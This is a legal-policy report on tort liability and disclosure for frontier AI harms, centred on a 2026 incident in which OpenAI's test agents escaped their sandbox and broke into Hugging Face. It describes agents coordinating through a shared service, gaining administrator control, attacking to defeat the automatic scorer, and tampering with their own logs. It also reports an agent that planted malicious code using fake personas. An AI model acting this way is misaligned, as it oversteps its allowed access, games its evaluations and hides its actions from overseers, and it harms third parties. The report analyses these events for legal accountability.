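# Liability and disclosure for long-tail risks from frontier AI development

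## What long-tail risk means in frontier AI development

Long-tail risk in frontier AI development covers two kinds of harm: rare losses so large that the company responsible may be unable to pay for them, and harms that come to light years after the decisions that caused them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes identify them by the computing power used in training, and some add a revenue test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps.

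A tool that ranks job applicants is risky because of how an employer uses it, but the general-purpose model it is built on can be risky because of its capabilities. Kierans and colleagues point out that this danger may arise during training, before anyone has put the model to a particular use.

Several kinds of rules could make developers responsible for the results. Courts can order them to pay damages. Legislatures can require them to buy insurance or set money aside in advance, and to disclose what they know to the public, regulators and investors. Legislatures can also make named executives personally responsible. Versions of these rules already govern nuclear power, chemicals, mining, asbestos and aviation. Whether they suit AI depends on what kind of hazard AI is.

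### Two meanings of "long tail"

Statisticians and insurers use "long-tail risk" to mean different things. On a statistician's graph of losses, with size on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical, most events cluster at the small end, and the curve thins to the right into a tail. Where the tail thins slowly, the events in it are rare but large enough to dominate the average. Suppose an activity carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $500 billion loss. Its expected cost is $500 million a year (0.001 × $500 billion), but there is about a 99 per cent chance that ten years will pass without such a loss (0.999 to the tenth power). An underwriter could therefore learn almost nothing about the danger from a decade without one. A tail loss is a rare loss so large that it may exceed what the responsible company can pay.

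In insurance, the tail is the time between the conduct a policy covers and the claim. Fire insurance has a short tail because the owner of a burnt warehouse reports the loss within days. Asbestos liability has a very long one because people who breathed in the fibres at work fell ill decades later. A late claim may be small, but by the time it arrives, the records and the company may no longer exist.

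AI could produce either a tail loss or a late claim. If an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself) broke out of a test and shut down a power grid, that would be a tail loss with no delay, because everyone would know the same afternoon. A late claim could arise if a coding agent left a weakness in a clinic's booking software and a thief found it eight years later, long after the developer had retired the model. Any large developer could afford to cover the clinic's loss, but the clinic would have to show where the flaw came from.

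The theft of a model could lead to an attack years later, with losses larger than any company could pay. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Kierans and colleagues list theft, followed by misuse to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, among the routes to catastrophe.

The delays recorded so far have lasted months. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organisations during tests in 2026 because an outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the organisations learned of this only when Anthropic contacted them months later.

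### Reasonable care and the danger that remains

Most liability for accidental harm in the United States rests on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Negligence doesn't cover the harm that some activities can cause despite reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the example of dynamite blasting, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Courts apply strict liability to such activities, which means that whoever conducts them pays for the harm whether or not they were at fault.

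If the blaster did not pay for the neighbour's broken roof, the damage would be an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that the people who profit from it do not bear. Porcaro wants penalties stiff enough to keep AI companies from "socializing their costs", or passing them on to outsiders in this way. Disclosure means telling others what a company knows about a hazard or an accident, whether by legal duty or by choice. Liability depends heavily on disclosure, because a victim who cannot find out what happened, or who caused it, has nobody to sue.

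The flying debris is an example of residual hazard, the danger that remains after reasonable precautions. For AI, the term must also cover the danger that remains after a developer has retired a model.

Model weights are the clearest case. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Once a thief has the weights, or the developer has published them, the developer cannot recall them, and copies can run on machines it cannot reach. Anyone with the weights, including a criminal, can then use the model without a provider blocking requests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did so for a legitimate purpose in July 2026. Its staff wanted to analyse the logs of a break-in, but the safety filters on commercial hosted models blocked the material because it looked like an attack. According to Hugging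 Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines.

Flaws may also pass from one model to the next. Developers use their models to speed up research on successors, and Kierans and colleagues, drawing on work by Stix and others, warn of a cycle in which human oversight shrinks with each round. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to one of the company's research models. Training then reinforced the cheating, which may have shaped how the finished model behaved in later tests. This case involves only one model, but if such a model wrote the tests or training data for its successor, the flaw could remain even after the developer deleted the original model.

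Code can also stay in use after the agent that wrote it is shut down. The Mondaq commentary describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent tried to place malicious code in a real open-source project and invented online personas to pressure the human maintainer into accepting it. If the maintainer had agreed, people who installed the project could have kept running that code long after the Institute switched the agent off. Accidental bugs in agent-written software persist in the same way and attract less attention.

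### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Agents can also do harm before their developer has sold anything, by leaving the environment where the developer trains or tests them. The best-documented example is the break-in that Hugging Face was investigating.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, now a released product. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, took most of the actions described below. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI reduced its usual cyber safeguards for the test to see the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated set of virtual machines, to keep the models off the internet.

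In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traced the isolation failures back to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service. An internal team noticed the notes late that month, along with some forbidden internet access. Responders linked a monitoring alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier episodes as signals that the company had missed or failed to act on.

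Some of the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. Between 10 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production infrastructure by using flaws in its systems and login credentials they had found exposed on the public internet. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of these agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

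Accounts of the attack's purpose differ. Hugging Face's engineers took it to be the theft of the test's solutions, according to their timeline, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood's account is stronger because they had the agents' recorded reasoning. They concluded that the agents could already produce the required answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get illegitimate answers past it. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions. None of this improved their scores. OpenAI later explained that its scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat.

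Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion first. Its staff shut the agents out, and the company told the public on 16 July. By then it had reported the matter to law enforcement and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but neither it nor OpenAI knew which model was behind them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network led to an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. It made the connection on 20 July and went public on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security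 team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair description of the alert, but OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face only after it had contacted the company.

The reported damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names suggested a connection with the test, and had read some operational records of search queries. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Agents had also used four accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another to store data. Hugging Face has not sued. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that its chief executive instead asked OpenAI for full records of the models' activity and $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences.

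The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI calls that suit meritless. California's attorney general sued on 16 November, claiming public nuisance and unfair competition. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The attorney general cites 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed attacks. As of that report, no court had ruled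 on the state's claims.

Commentators disagree about how much of this was residual hazard and how much was carelessness. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, an opinion piece from the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Weil judged that the company's precautions "were not obviously careless" and saw the incident as a risk that persists despite reasonable care. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. The August reports, which came out after Weil wrote, strengthen the case for carelessness, since OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the shared service in June and had let the run continue. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

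The AI Security Institute's tests are better evidence for a danger that remains even when people take care. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and no barrier failed, yet they recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test sessions, according to the Mondaq commentary.

### Five conditions behind industrial rules

Rules for hazardous industries usually depend on five conditions: victims and regulators can identify the operator, the hazard stays where inspectors can examine it, someone can bound or price the largest loss, investigators can trace harm to its source, and the operator can end the hazard. This report uses the list as its own working test for whether a rule transfers to AI, but the list has no legal standing. No industry meets all five conditions perfectly. For example, many asbestos victims could not say whose fibres had made them ill.

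A nuclear power station has a licensed, publicly known operator. Kierans and colleagues add that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties, such as intruders, if the operators failed to secure the plant. Hugging Face, by contrast, did not know who its attacker was for the first few days, and found out because OpenAI came forward. Responsibility was then about as clear as it ever is, because a solvent company had admitted that its models were responsible. Other cases will be less clear. In the Anthropic tests, an outside partner had set up the faulty environment, so a victim could reasonably ask which of the two companies was the operator. If a model's weights are stolen, the operator is the thief.

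Inspection works for a reactor or a mine because the site stays in one place. A frontier model held on its developer's servers could be inspected in much the same way, provided somebody has the right to look. At present, Kierans and colleagues warn, outside regulators may be unable to see models that a company uses only internally. The agents in July worked from OpenAI's test machines, a sandbox on another company's cloud platform, other people's accounts and eventually from inside Hugging Face, so an inspector who visited OpenAI's data centre that weekend would have seen only part of the hazard.

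The United States' Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident but, as Kierans and colleagues observe, does nothing to limit the harm itself. A legislature could set a similar cap for AI, but the evidence for choosing the figure is poor. One break-in with modest damage and some 80 self-reported losses of control give a rough idea of how often containment fails, but not of how bad the worst case could be. Weil illustrates this by supposing that the same escape had been aimed at critical infrastructure, where the harm could have exceeded anything OpenAI could pay.

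Tracing succeeded in July because OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials while investigating its own network, then asked Hugging Face to revoke them. The source was still unknown when Hugging Face published its first account, and it might have stayed unknown for longer had OpenAI not done both. To reconstruct what the agents had done and why, METR and Redwood relied on about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI chose to hand over. Worryingly, the agents had tampered with their own logs. Tracing the source and reconstructing events would be harder for a late claim, because few companies keep such records for eight years.

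Operators can shut down a reactor or close a mine, but waste and polluted water remain as hazards that somebody must pay to manage. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. A developer can do this while it holds every copy of a model, but not for weights that have passed out of its control or for code that its agents have left in other people's software.

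### The objection that AI is too unlike nuclear power

Some critics think comparing AI with nuclear technology is misleading, and Kierans and colleagues, who favour the comparison, cite two of them. Kapoor objects that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophic events, none of which carries over to AI. Kierans and colleagues cite Baum's work for a different concern, that the origins and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are unclear, unlike those of a nuclear accident. If that is right, regulators would lack much of the knowledge needed to apply rules based on decades of reactor engineering to AI.

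Kierans and colleagues reply that their model is civilian nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. They add that better catalogues of AI risks now make it easier to borrow the nuclear industry's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a plant is safe in specified scenarios. This reply addresses arms races but is weaker against Kapoor's other points, because a power station is also centralised and physically constrained, and it fails in discrete events. These properties make a reactor easy to find, inspect and shut down, and copied weights have none of them.

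The objection is stronger against adopting nuclear law whole than against borrowing particular rules. Kierans and colleagues recommend something closer to the latter, agreeing with writers who would match each legal instrument to the class of harm it handles best. A duty to keep logs requires only an identifiable developer, and frontier developers are few and well known. A fund for closing down a model makes sense only if closing it down ends the danger, which was plausible for OpenAI's locked-away prototype but would not be for a model whose weights anyone can download.

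## Who must pay: negligence, strict liability and product law

When an AI model harms someone in the United States, the victim's main legal remedy is tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for an injury. Each state has its own version. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. Strict liability for dangerous activities and the special rules for defective products might also apply, but the courts have settled neither question.

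The Hugging Face break-in is a good case for comparing these rules because the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit were absent. Weil points out that OpenAI had identified itself, had publicly described how it weakened the models' safeguards, and could afford to pay. Even so, the outcome of a claim by Hugging Face would have been uncertain.

### Proving negligence

A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

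As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. OpenAI could hardly have called the risk unforeseeable, since it was measuring how well its models broke into computers. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined much the same accident. In their example, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the containment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable under existing law.

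The kind of loss is a more serious difficulty for a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law protects people against purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Hugging Face could argue that the agents had damaged its property, since it had to rebuild the affected machines. OpenAI could answer that the hardware still worked, so Hugging Face had suffered only a financial loss, which OpenAI had no duty to prevent.

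Ramakrishnan calls the wider gap the "remedial black-hole problem". If a developer carelessly builds a sales agent that defrauds a customer, neither the developer nor anyone else owes the customer a duty of care under existing doctrine. He argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. A break-in is plainly such an act, but the proposed duty concerns releasing an agent, so a court would have to extend it to cover one that escaped from a test.

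Breach means falling short of reasonable care, and nobody has settled what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that in other fields, judges and juries look for a safety statute the defendant violated or an industry standard it ignored. Frontier AI has few of either, so a court can fall back on a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a company should take a precaution if the burden of doing so (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

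Whether OpenAI was careless to carry on with the July test depends heavily on the estimates used, as an example with invented figures shows. If stopping the test would have cost $5 million and removed a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million clean-up, the expected saving was $1 million. That is less than the cost of stopping, so carrying on was reasonable. If stopping would also have removed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agents would attack a power company and cause $20 billion of damage, the expected saving rises to $21 million, and carrying on was careless. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of such an attack, so competent experts could testify on either side.

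In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Weil wrote that Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards. He doubted it would succeed, given what OpenAI knew at the time and the benefit of testing a less constrained model. OpenAI's August report provided a better argument. Staff had found agents in control of a shared service on 5 July, and the company resumed the tests two days later. A jury could decide whether resuming them was careless without a theory of how to train a safe model.

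OpenAI might point out, as it did when California sued, that other laboratories have had similar failures. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios.

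Hugging Face would have had none of this evidence if OpenAI had not published it. A plaintiff can normally demand a defendant's internal records only after a judge has allowed the case to go forward. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. He expects that victims of egregious behaviour will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but he worries that the expense and uncertainty reduce what victims can get in a settlement and may deter some from suing.

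Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was a foreseeable result of the breach. If the breach was resuming the tests, Hugging Face could satisfy both requirements, because there would have been no attack without the tests. If the breach was switching off the safeguards, OpenAI could argue that the agents might have got past them anyway. OpenAI could also ask the jury to assign some of the fault to Hugging Face for the flaws in its own systems. In California, a finding of shared fault would reduce the award but not defeat the claim.

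Most victims would find causation much harder to prove. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses a model to help steal a woman's bank login, and she may never learn that AI was involved. When a third party misuses a model, courts also have to decide whether the misuse was foreseeable. If it wasn't, they usually treat it as an intervening cause that frees the developer from liability. AI companies have publicly warned of many kinds of misuse, which makes it difficult for them to argue that they couldn't have foreseen it. Some courts have nevertheless protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings because they thought imposing it would be bad policy, and states could split over AI in the same way. In her federal *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against OpenAI, Madison Askins raises the issue of third-party misuse by alleging that ChatGPT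 "actively assisted and encouraged" an attacker.

### Why an employer's liability does not reach an AI agent

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable, however carefully it had hired, trained and instructed that person. This rule, *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, so it applies only when an employee has committed one. Weil explains that an AI system is not an employee or a legal person and has no duties in tort to breach.

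A legislature could change this by treating models as employees, but victims would then have the least protection against the models that have gone furthest wrong. Employers pay only for wrongs that employees commit in the course of the job. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The July agents were pursuing the test score that OpenAI had given them as a goal, so OpenAI would probably have had to pay. If they had been pursuing a goal of their own, acquired by accident during training, the company would probably have escaped liability.

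California took a more modest step with section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its central rule, which bars the defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The nonprofit must still identify a law that OpenAI or its staff broke.

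Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime statute. The equivalent federal law covers people who access a computer "intentionally", which is a poor fit for a containment failure. The California statute applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It cites the decision to disable cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. LASST also alleges that OpenAI then failed to supervise the agents carefully, according to Business Today. These facts would also support a negligence claim, but to win under the computer crime statute,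 LASST has to show what people at OpenAI knew, as well as what they should have done.

LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without authorisation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It is not seeking damages. To show that it has a right to sue, it claims that the break-in forced it to divert staff and money into educating regulators and the public (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the theory has some support.

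According to CNBC, which Constantin cites, this was probably the first public case to try to hold a developer liable for harm done by its own rogue systems. Neither this case nor the California attorney general's was brought by a victim claiming compensation for negligence, so both could end without a ruling on what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer.

### Strict liability and the six factors of section 520

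Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Victims do not have to prove a breach of duty. Strict liability also gives a developer a financial reason to run fewer tests, because each one adds to its expected liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care lacks this incentive because it pays nothing for the harm its tests may still cause.

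Judges decide which activities qualify, and many of them use section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They don't bind courts but carry great weight. Section 520 has six factors:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to people or their property
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
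- the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
- the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A plaintiff doesn't need all six factors, but one is rarely enough. The summer's intrusions are a closer case than the Mondaq commentary suggests, which finds every factor satisfied and concludes that it "isn't a close call". Much depends on how the court describes the activity. "Developing frontier AI" includes a great deal of harmless work, while "testing a model's ability to hack with its safeguards reduced" is narrower and more like blasting.

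The commentary cites the stolen credentials and breached systems as evidence of the degree of risk. One accident isn't enough to show how likely accidents are, but the AI Security Institute's tests and the other losses of control that OpenAI has reported suggest that such accidents are not rare. This factor probably favours the plaintiff in cases about hacking tests.

The likely size of the harm is less clear. Hugging Face's losses were modest, so a plaintiff would have to rely on what similar agents might have done elsewhere. A judge could accept expert evidence about attacks on power grids or dismiss it as speculation.

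Weil relies most on the third factor, since he saw the break-in as a residual hazard. The August reports weaken his argument, because OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by keeping the tests switched off. A plaintiff may plead both negligence and strict liability, but strong proof that ordinary care would have stopped the agents weakens the argument that the danger would have remained despite such care. The AI Security Institute's sessions fit Weil's argument better, since no barrier failed in them. OpenAI's lawyers could still say that cutting off internet access would have removed the danger, and the plaintiff would have to answer that some abilities can't be tested offline.

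Common usage is the most contested factor. The American Law Institute's commentary treats an activity as common when many people in the community customarily do it. Driving is dangerous but common, so drivers are liable only if they are negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that only a few firms develop frontier models, which suggests that the activity is uncommon. The Institute's later Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two conditions: the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Its commentary complicates the argument that frontier development is uncommon, because it says an activity can be common even if only one company does it, as when an electricity supplier's wires reach most buildings in town.

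Chatbots and coding agents already reach a great many homes and offices, so OpenAI could compare itself to an electricity supplier. The comparison works well for a model that millions of people use, but poorly for an unreleased prototype in a hacking test that nobody outside the company had any connection with. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to describe the activity narrowly, and to do so soon, because such tests may become routine as more companies build agents.

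The place factor makes sense for dynamite, which is more dangerous in a city than in a desert. Mondaq's commentator applies it to business software that turned into a tool for intrusion, but that change concerns the software's purpose and has little to do with place. A better argument is that a hacking test belongs on machines with no route to the internet. OpenAI had intended to isolate its machines, so it would say that it chose a suitable place and the isolation failed.

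Value to the community can also be argued either way, but if anything it favours OpenAI. The commentary weighs the danger against the value of letting agents loose on strangers, an activity with no value. A judge would have to weigh the danger against the value of the testing itself, which lets developers and governments find out what a model can do before criminals get hold of it.

A judge who accepted the narrow description could reasonably apply strict liability to the July incident. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect resistance, because courts are generally reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities. Courts also tend not to apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left the manufacturer's control. Section 520 therefore suits accidents in a developer's own tests better than harm from a model that thousands of customers are already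 using.

### Chatbots as products

Product liability mainly covers goods that a company has sold. It recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one cracked bottle in a good batch, and the manufacturer is liable for it however careful it was. A design defect affects every unit. A failure to warn leaves users unaware of a danger.

Design-defect cases are closer to negligence than to strict liability, though people often use "strict liability" for all of product law. The AI policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test. The court compares the design's danger with its usefulness, usually by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Courts in some states instead ask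 whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot might propose, as the safer alternative, one that ends conversations about suicide and refers the user to a crisis line. A safer alternative to a set of model weights is harder to specify, since engineers do not choose the individual numbers. Ramakrishnan doubts that serious flaws in a model's behaviour count as manufacturing defects, so plaintiffs may have trouble using the rule for those defects, which is the strictest of the three.

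Product liability law covers a chatbot only if a court treats it as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts had mostly refused to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

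The *Garcia* ruling decided only whether the case could proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so *Garcia* produced no verdict or appeal. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly decided whether software in general is a product or a service.

Lawyers have responded by pleading several theories at once. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) pleads both defective design and failure to warn under strict liability, then pleads both again under negligence. The plaintiff in *St. Clair v. X.AI*, who alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexual images, pleads all three product defects along with negligence, public nuisance and several other claims, according to *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026). The state of Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief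 executive, Sam Altman, in June for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026).

More states followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight that sued on a single day. Many of the claims resembled those that states had just settled with Meta over social media. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a consumer protection case about harmful advice and addiction in children. These suits may establish whether a chatbot is a product, but they concern what chatbots tell their users, so the answer would be of limited help to the victim of an escaped agent.

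The main obstacle to a product liability claim over the Hugging Face incident is that OpenAI had not supplied the prototype to anyone. Ramakrishnan says product law would miss internal use, stolen weights and many open releases for the same reason. The Mondaq commentary says that product liability needs a user who bought or relied on the product, but most states also let injured bystanders sue. Ramakrishnan also objects that product law directs jurors to the finished article and the consumer's interests, when the important question may be how the company behaved. That was so in July, when the important question was why the tests resumed.

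Congress could decide that AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, which is a specific promise about the product. According to Stone, the bill would also make deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to use, liable if they misuse it and harm someone. Individuals, groups of victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could all bring cases. The bill was still a proposal when Stone wrote in February 2026, and Ramakrishnan also describes it as a proposal in an article that mentions events as late as July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Under the Act, people suing over chatbots would not have to argue that software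 is a product. The Act would help less in a case like Hugging Face's, because a warning to users doesn't protect a third party whose servers are under attack.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law to fill the gap until regulators have proper powers over frontier AI, and to support regulation after that. Their reservations are mostly practical. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, a company can't pay more than it has, and courts don't compensate harms such as election interference. The law also develops slowly, because most cases settle and the rest can take years. But they think courts adapt to new technology more easily than agencies do, and that an industry would find it harder to capture courts in many states than a single regulator.

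Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be the main tool for governing AI. He treats AI risk as an externality and compares it with carbon emissions. Governments can tax carbon because each tonne adds a roughly known amount to climate damage, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, he thinks, the risk of a single decision is hard to measure in advance, but the harm is easier to trace afterwards. He also argues that no regulator can write rules that would make an extremely capable model safe, because nobody knows how to build a safe one. A developer that expected to pay for every accident would have a reason to fund the missing research. A developer liable only for negligence would not, since reasonable care requires only established precautions.

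The July incident supports part of Weil's argument. It did limited harm but revealed a larger danger, and his scheme depends on such cases because under it courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. But a liability system also needs victims who are willing to sue. Hugging Face had an identified and solvent defendant, yet it asked for computing power and records instead of suing. Weil's point about ignorance is stronger for some dangers than for others. Nobody can write a rule that guarantees a well-behaved model, but a regulator could easily have required OpenAI to stop a test once agents had escaped from it, and that would have been enough in July.

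To get around the slowness of courts, Weil proposes that legislatures enact strict liability and compulsory insurance. That would work, but his plan, like regulation, then has to wait for legislators. He also accepts that liability works poorly when companies can move abroad, when a foreign government steals a model, or when one developer's open release pushes its rivals to hurry and a rival then causes the harm. These concessions bring the two sides closer than the titles of their articles suggest. They still disagree about strict liability and about which institution should act first.

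Ball observes that many recent American successes, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches and internet services, have had some protection from liability. Software has had even more, because companies disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and there is no agreed standard of care for programmers. He fears that ordinary tort liability could halt this innovation, but he doubts that the protection will last for AI and isn't sure that it should.

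His examples show that protected industries can flourish, but not that the protection was the cause. Since 1916, American carmakers have faced negligence suits from drivers they never dealt with, and the industry still grew enormously. Terms of service also bind only the people who accept them, so the software model doesn't settle liability to third parties such as Hugging Face.

Ramakrishnan states the worry more precisely. Suppose, for illustration, that a model for finding security flaws would bring society $100 million of benefits, of which the developer would earn $20 million, and would cause $30 million of expected harm despite reasonable care. Society would gain $70 million from its release. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million and so withhold the model, but under negligence it would release it. Weil replies that governments should pay for such benefits through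 grants, prizes and tax credits, rather than let developers pass their risks on to strangers. He is right in principle, but until such subsidies exist and go to the right models, strict liability will keep some useful models off the market. The objection is weaker against strict liability for internal tests alone, which would not make a developer liable for what its customers do with a model.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. Under the existing doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from an accident such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. He proposes a similar rule for what he calls behavioural malfunction, which a court might find where a model did something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, violated society's clear expectations of safety, or acted against its developer's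 specific intentions. The plaintiff could then go to the jury without further evidence of breach. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

The July agents would meet any of these definitions. Hugging Face could have gone before a jury with its own server logs, and OpenAI would have had good reason to produce its records to defend itself. That would help victims who have no access to the company's internal records.

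Jurors may infer that someone was careless with the barrel because barrels do not usually fall out of windows otherwise. But if models sometimes misbehave even when developers take every reasonable precaution, as Weil believes, then misbehaviour is much weaker evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan can still defend the rule as fair, since the developer holds the evidence and can better afford to produce it. However, a developer that proved it had been careful would pay nothing, and the victim would bear the loss.

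Bills in Rhode Island and New York would put that cost on the developer. As Weil describes them, they apply when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The original developer would pay, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent. If such a rule had covered internal tests, Hugging Face would not have had to show what OpenAI's staff should have done on 5 July, or persuade a judge that testing an AI model is like blasting with dynamite.

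## Losses larger than the company: why ordinary damages deter too little

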